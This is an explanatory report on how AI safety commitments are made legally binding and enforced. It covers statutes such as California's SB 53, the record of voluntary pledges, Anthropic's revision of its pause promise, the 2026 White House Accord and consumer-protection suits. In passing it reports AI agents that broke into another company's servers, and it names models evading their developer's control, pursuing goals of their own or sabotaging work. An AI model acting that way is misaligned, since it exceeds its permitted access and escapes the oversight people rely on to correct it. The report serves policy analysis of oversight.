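# Enforcing AI safety commitments: law, liability, contracts and funding

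## What makes a safety promise legally binding

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do or not do something in order to reduce the risks of its models. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and mainly concern severe harms such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. In May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other companies agreed to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Six US companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcement was announced. California and the European Union have turned parts of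 what the companies promised into law.

### One promise in five forms

The legal force of a promise such as "we will test each model for loss of control before release" can range from almost none to a duty that a state can punish someone for breaking, even if the wording stays the same.

The sample promise creates no legal duty of its own when it is made as a pledge to a government. The Seoul text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, contains a similar promise that the companies will assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". The same text labels the commitments voluntary and lets the companies' approaches "evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* points out that companies can withdraw from such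 pledges whenever they want and may face no repercussions.

A pledge can still have indirect legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, pursues companies that deceive their customers, and the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce the earlier White House pledges of July 2023. Wildeford adds a slower route through negligence law. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so a test that most developers run can become the standard for judging a developer that skipped it.

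Many developers also put their promises into a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for, what thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model crosses one. The company writes this document and can change it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* called such policies "voluntary and unenforceable" in 2024, a fair description at the time that is now out of date in the EU and California. Where no law refers to the framework, it remains a public statement by the company.

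A safety promise in a contract is owed to a particular party, so a customer who bought access to a model on the condition that the developer tests it can sue if the developer does not. People outside the contract usually cannot sue unless it makes them third-party beneficiaries, which means it gives them the right to enforce it. The two parties can also agree to drop the clause, and a customer who wants the new model quickly may be willing to. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026), a trade commentary, describes a system in which ethical constraints are "optional, negotiable, and subject to competitive pressure".

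The company might instead put the promise in its charter, the founding document that its directors must follow. Shareholders may then be able to sue over it, or a state official if the company is a non-profit. The weakness is that shareholders often stand to gain from an early release. In a June 2024 open letter quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees similarly said they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

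The strongest form is a duty in a statute, but its effect depends on the drafting, as California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows. Under the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. SB 53 does not itself order the test in the sample promise, but a company whose framework contains that promise violates the law if it skips the test. The company may also amend the framework, so long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. California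 therefore holds a company to its promise only while the promise remains in the framework. A company could not remove the requirement this way if a statute ordered the test directly.

### What enforcement needs

Even a statutory duty can go unenforced. Enforcement needs a duty specific enough for a company to breach, a party with standing to sue, information that reveals the breach, a sanction that matters to the company, and an enforcer with money and staff.

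The sample promise is not specific enough, because it defines neither "each model" nor "release". "Each model" may or may not include an updated version of an old one. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system and relied on evaluations of the earlier model. Google said that it had also run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it published a new model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Model Republic inferred that Deep Think had been running on that new model all along. Without a definition of "each model", it is unclear whether this would break a promise to test each one. The meaning of "release" matters too. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could use a dangerous model inside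 its own offices for months without deploying it, although separate provisions of the statute cover internal use. Even with those definitions, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear".

Standing is the right of a person or body to bring a particular claim to court. In public enforcement, a government agency or prosecutor investigates and sues, while in private enforcement the injured person does. A private right of action is a provision that lets private persons sue over breach of a statute. SB 53 mixes the two kinds of enforcement: only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty over a broken framework, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue on their own behalf. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain the usual division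 by who holds the information. The victim of a broken contract or a car crash generally knows whom to sue, so the law can leave enforcement to the victim. Where victims cannot easily find out who harmed them, as with much pollution, society needs public investigators. A skipped safety test looks more like the pollution case, because it may have no victim yet and the people who know about it work for the company.

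That makes information the hardest of the five to supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements against three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand that the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. In Rost's assessment, voluntary commitments by AI laboratories fail all three. US regulation of medical devices that use AI meets all three, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before sale, collects reports of adverse events and can withdraw a device from the market. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are his own, but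 the comparison is useful because the FDA has a right to information before a device is released, while the laboratories choose what to disclose.

Courts and agencies have three main sanctions. A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Damages are money it pays to compensate an injured person, and the duty to pay them is called liability. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. Damages are poorly suited to enforcing a promise to test before release, because if a skipped test leads to no accident, there is nobody to compensate. An injunction works well for such a promise, but only if someone learns in time that the test was skipped.

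Finally, enforcement depends on the enforcer's resources, which are easy to overlook when a law passes. The FDA and the international nuclear inspectorate performed best on accountability in Rost's sample, yet the FDA has cut its workforce by about 15 per cent, which raises doubts about whether it can review a growing number of devices.

### When a sanction deters

Economists since Jeremy Bentham have reasoned about sanctions by weighing what an offender gains against what the offender can expect to lose. Applied to a safety promise, a company that cares only about money will keep its word when

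p × q × S + R > B

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, q the chance that the enforcer then proves it, S the sanction, R the expected loss of reputation and B the gain from breaching. R already averages over the cases where the breach becomes public and those where it stays secret.

Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping the test lets a company release a model early and gain $50 million. The chance of detection is 0.3, the chance of proof is 0.5 and the sanction is $1 million. The company's expected penalty is then 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $150,000. Leaving reputation aside, the gain is more than 300 times the expected penalty. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

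| Invented case | p | q | S | p × q × S | More than $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.3 | 0.5 | $1 million | $150,000 | No |
| Certain detection and proof | 1 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Larger sanction only | 0.3 | 0.5 | $334 million | $50.1 million | Yes |
| Better detection and proof, larger sanction | 0.6 | 0.8 | $105 million | $50.4 million | Yes |

With a $1 million sanction, no amount of auditing is enough on its own. The sanction has to be hundreds of times larger, or about a hundred times larger if detection and proof also improve. An injunction instead removes B, the gain from skipping the test, because the company cannot release the model until it has run the test.

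The weak term differs from one law to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar condition for India's data-protection law, using a compliance cost of 100 million rupees a year, a maximum penalty of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a breach both occurs and leads to a sanction, the company expects to lose 525 million rupees by not complying, about five times the cost of compliance. Complying would be cheaper at any chance above roughly 3 per cent. The penalty is therefore large enough, but the regulator could still fail to catch violators.

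Reputation could in principle close the gap in the invented AI case. R would have to be about $49.85 million, which at a 15 per cent chance of exposure means a loss of some $332 million when the breach comes out. That is about 0.02 per cent of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking funds, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But investors might not react at all. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of British firms when financial regulators announced penalties against them. They found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fines where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but no such loss where it had hurt third parties. A VoxEU column on the same research, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in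 financial markets*, gives environmental crime as an example of harm to third parties and concludes that fines for such wrongs should be much larger. The firms were not AI companies, and a customer might well worry about a model that its developer had failed to test. But many of the people whom an uncontrolled model could hurt would be strangers to the developer, and the British evidence gives little reason to count on R in such cases.

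Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly clearing a guilty party lowers the expected penalty for a breach, and that wrongly punishing an innocent one narrows the difference in expected penalty between breaking the rule and keeping it. If the regulator in the invented case also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly penalising a compliant company that it investigated, the effective value of q would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Vague duties make both errors more likely, so poor drafting can weaken deterrence.

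A legislature must also choose whether to punish the dangerous act or the harm that follows. Suppose skipping the test creates a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. A law that punished only the disaster would need a sanction of around $100 billion to deter companies, even if detection were certain. Few companies could pay that much, and a company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, so the threat does not fully deter it. Punishing the skipped test instead would require a sanction of only $1 billion, the expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell give this as a reason to prefer sanctions on acts when the parties have limited assets, though they note that the expected harm from an act can be hard to calculate. It is very hard to calculate for acts that could lead to loss of control of an AI model.

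### Why a binding rule can still be a bad one

A duty can meet all five requirements and still do little good, or even cause harm. Wildeford's main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. He also suggests that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, and that strict standards keep them off the road. The danger for AI is that a legislature writes a test into law and companies must keep running it after it stops measuring anything useful.

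Rules also cost money even when they work. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise spending on safety but cut the profits from using language models, which might slow their adoption. The model assumes perfect enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when enforcement is imperfect, companies may take excessive precautions to avoid being mistakenly found at fault.

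A weak rule aimed at the wrong company can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests in safety first and a specialist company that builds on its model and adds more. Without regulation, the specialist always adds a fixed amount on top of what it receives. If the law sets a minimum for the finished product, the developer can cut its contribution and leave the specialist to make up the difference. In an example with invented numbers, where each company's revenue share and cost factor are set to 1, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.5 without a rule, for a total of 1.0. A rule that requires 0.9 from the specialist's product lets the developer contribute nothing, and the total falls to 0.9 even though both companies comply.

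Legislatures may favour weak rules because those are the ones they can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Wildeford sees some sense in letting industry practice come before law. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory, and the trial period showed which ones worked. He doubts that AI will allow as much time. Aviation had decades and could learn from each crash, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no chance to correct the rules.

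SB 53 is designed to stay current by having a state agency recommend changes to its key definitions every year and by letting developers revise their frameworks. Because developers can make these revisions, a company can adopt a better test without waiting for the legislature, but it can also use the same procedure to remove an old promise it finds inconvenient.

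## Voluntary pledges and how far companies kept them

AI companies have made four main sets of safety pledges since 2023: eight commitments to the White House that year, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, their own safety frameworks, and the White House Accord of September 2026. When the companies made these pledges, none carried a penalty for breaking them. The companies' record of keeping them gives some idea of how companies behave when little besides reputation holds them to a promise.

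### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

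The companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, known as red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other five commitments covered rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing reports on what models can do, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

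The July version of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders could have signed and had almost no obligations. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House set up no body to check whether companies kept them in the meantime.

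In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned the point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgements and agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent, and the whole team then settled the rest. Companies earned roughly half the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores are much better than guesswork but still depend a good deal on judgement, and the researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

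The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early probably explains little by itself. Six of the seven July signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, and they averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average of the companies that signed after it.

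The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

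The study has two average scores for securing model weights because it treats Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives the 17 per cent average in the summary. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9 per cent. Securing weights is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

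The top score overstates how well companies did, because those that made no image or audio models received the marking points automatically, although the eight that did make such models still averaged 83.9 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. The companies seem to have done best on promises they already had a commercial reason to keep.

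The study's main limitation is that it scores only public disclosure, not private conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Secrecy about weight security can even be sensible, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met every indicator on weights, so the others could probably disclose more.

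The scoring could also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 per cent average therefore measures how much companies could document, and the share of promises they kept may be higher or lower.

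Companies' own accounts do not establish whether they kept their pledges. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers rejected this because the commitment called for more than publication. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

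The Seoul commitments drew in companies from more countries, including Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. In the text published by the UK government, each of the 16 original signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than earlier ones. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

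That promise is much stronger than any in the 2023 commitments, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The text provides for no inspector and no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

Some companies published nothing comparable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, which had published the first one before Seoul. Even if all twelve were original Seoul signatories, four of the 16 would have had no framework a year after the deadline. The pledge probably encouraged companies to write frameworks, though it is hard to say how many would have done so anyway. According to Anthropic's announcement of the third version of its policy (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

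Companies find it harder to keep to a safety framework than to publish one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a review of the first year. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that this would prevent rushed work. Few companies have published anything so candid, but the episode also shows that a company can respond to a breach by loosening the rule it broke.

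A larger dispute followed in May 2025, when Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus without first defining its next tier of safeguards, although its original policy had promised to do so. Anthropic had already revised that promise, so whether it broke its word depends on which version of the policy it is held to. Obsolete later clarified that the company's version-history page did not highlight the revision, but a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it.

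The most serious later evidence comes from a September 2026 *New York Times* report on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary of the report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, which was carried out without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to red-team its models for cyber capabilities, and it had the highest score in the study of those commitments. The reporting does not establish that OpenAI broke a particular pledge, because a promise to test seldom specifies how thorough the tests must be or how the company must respond to staff warnings.

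### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework once contained the industry's best-known unilateral promise. The 2023 version set out a system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

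Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations include having strong evidence, at each capability threshold, that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

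Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The policy does not require delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that most worries people. An April revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is without a written policy.

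Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would be unable to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also doubts that it could meet the highest standards alone. Its announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

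The old thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

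On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail, in writing, how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement, and no outsider had the power to object. The sequence does not prove that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

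Critics answered that a promise was never worth much if it lasts only until it becomes difficult to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. He also describes the likely effect on other companies: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

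Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They note that the old commitment always had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

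Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would have hurt the company and might not have made the world safer. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and benefited from the trust the promise earned. In the deterrence condition set out earlier, the sanction S was zero, so only the reputational loss R could offset the gain from going ahead. By amending the policy before the promise came due, Anthropic also avoided the larger loss of reputation that an open breach would have caused. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation that justified the change "has not yet arisen".

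The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic signed the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for competitors being careless. But the commitments let companies revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, and Anthropic explained its change at length. Critics therefore have little basis for holding a company to even the strongest promise in the Seoul text.

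Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and some of the changes have tightened it. The April revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February, took effect on 8 July. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy must establish which version was in force at the time of the conduct in question.

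### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but researchers have studied a similar programme in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s by launching Responsible Care, which made membership conditional on following codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with local communities.

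King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members did not cut emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggests that they improved more slowly. Responsible Care had no explicit sanctions, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, which made that reputation less valuable to the members that did.

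Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that plants in the programme polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside it. They also found, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), that the programme cut accidents by more than two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and endangers its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on strangers. If so, self-regulation can help companies do what already serves their interests, but it does much less where the benefit goes to others.

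AI safety promises cover some harms that fall directly on the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and others that would fall mostly on other people, such as a biological attack or an uncontrolled model. The comparison with the chemical industry is imperfect because chemical companies were managing hazards that engineers already understood. King and Lenox could also test the chemical industry's programme only because companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government. No equivalent public record exists for the risks of AI models, so an AI trade association could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

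### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the first of these pledges to include outside checks of a company's own controls. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not. Basu describes the document as one page long and deliberately light-touch. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments, which had no dates at first. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

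| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
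| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by hiring one on 31 December and then receive no findings for years. The roadmap lets each company choose its own timetable for the full controls, and the board committee need only "aim" to meet. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. The auditors report to the company's own board, so outsiders may learn little unless the company publishes the reports. The audits will also be credible only if the auditors have enough access and independence.

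Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When asked how the government would respond to misuse, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, the consumer-protection agency. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

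Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has a group of officials behind it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force and helps run its working group on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Another official is building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures early. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

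Officials could still create problems for a company that ignored them, and the companies have other business with the government to protect. That pressure may get auditors hired on time, but it is less reliable than a legal duty because it depends on whether the administration in office wants to use it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Unless that body could punish its members, it would have the same weakness as Responsible Care.

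### What voluntary pledges can achieve

The best argument for pledges is speed. The first White House commitments came almost two and a half years before SB 53 took effect, and the six Accord companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing. No US federal statute required either step, and Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, so pledges may be the federal government's only realistic option.

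Pledges also let companies try out practices before a legislature fixes them in law. Wang and colleagues, whose study is critical of the signatories, accept that voluntary measures let companies test different approaches, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and use the same practices in several countries. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this led its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. If the three-month rule had been in a statute, changing it would have required a new law.

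The frameworks changed what at least one company did. By Anthropic's own account, its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025 along with its other ASL-3 safeguards. The company had commercial and legal reasons to build such filters anyway. Still, the old policy made the safeguards a condition of releasing the model, so a team that wanted a launch had a reason to help finish them.

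Some pledges then became law. Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly to the companies' frameworks. Lawmakers could require every large developer to write and publish a framework because several had already shown that it was feasible. They most readily adopted the documentation requirements. SB 53, for example, lets each developer decide whether its framework promises a pause. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

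The standard of reasonable care in negligence cases can also rise or fall depending on whether companies widely keep a pledge or abandon it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding its Risk Reports. If those companies do, an injured person will find it harder to persuade a court that a careful developer would have paused.

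## Suing over safety claims under consumer-protection and nuisance law

A government can sue a company over a voluntary safety promise that misled people, even if no AI statute required the promise. US consumer-protection law forbids businesses, including AI companies, from deceiving the public. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its version of that law after the company's AI agents broke into another company's servers. The state also needed a claim of public nuisance, an old doctrine for conduct that endangers a community, because the people at risk from an escaped AI agent are often not its developer's customers.

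### How a promise becomes a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that it fooled any particular customer.

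Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests each model for loss of control before release, then sells them one it has not tested. The statement is false, and a reasonable buyer would take it literally. Whether it is material depends more on the buyer. A hospital that plans to let an AI agent work inside its computer network would probably care a great deal, while someone who wants help with cover letters might not. The FTC's policy makes materiality easier to prove by presuming it for express claims and for claims that significantly concern health or safety.

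The agency has used this method for years to enforce privacy promises, many of which companies made voluntarily. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear when recipients had several ways to save them. The FTC has also brought such cases over AI. In 2024, it alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

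The weakness of Section 5 is its light sanction for a first deception. The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main shortcut for recovering customers' money. It usually gets an order not to deceive people again. Violating that order can be expensive. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. A developer that misdescribes its testing for the first time faces a much smaller risk.

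State laws often go further. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of the three words supports a separate claim. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, so a plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a breach of another statute. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but a common one weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for a first violation and does not have to show that anyone relied on the company's words or lost money.

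### Statements that are hard to sue over

Much of what developers say about safety is too vague for a court to call false. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. The complaint opens by contrasting the company's talk of "safe and beneficial" AI with the secrecy of its models. A judge could easily treat "safe and beneficial" as puffery, the legal term for boasts that no reasonable buyer takes as fact. By contrast, a court could check a claim like "We monitor every test" against the company's records.

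Promises about the future are also hard to challenge as deceptive, because a company that sincerely says it will pause in dangerous circumstances has told the truth about its intentions, even if it changes its mind two years later. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. A deception claim over that removal would probably fail for this reason, since the company announced and explained the change. The claim would be stronger if the company had privately decided not to pause while still advertising the promise, but an outsider would struggle to prove that without internal documents.

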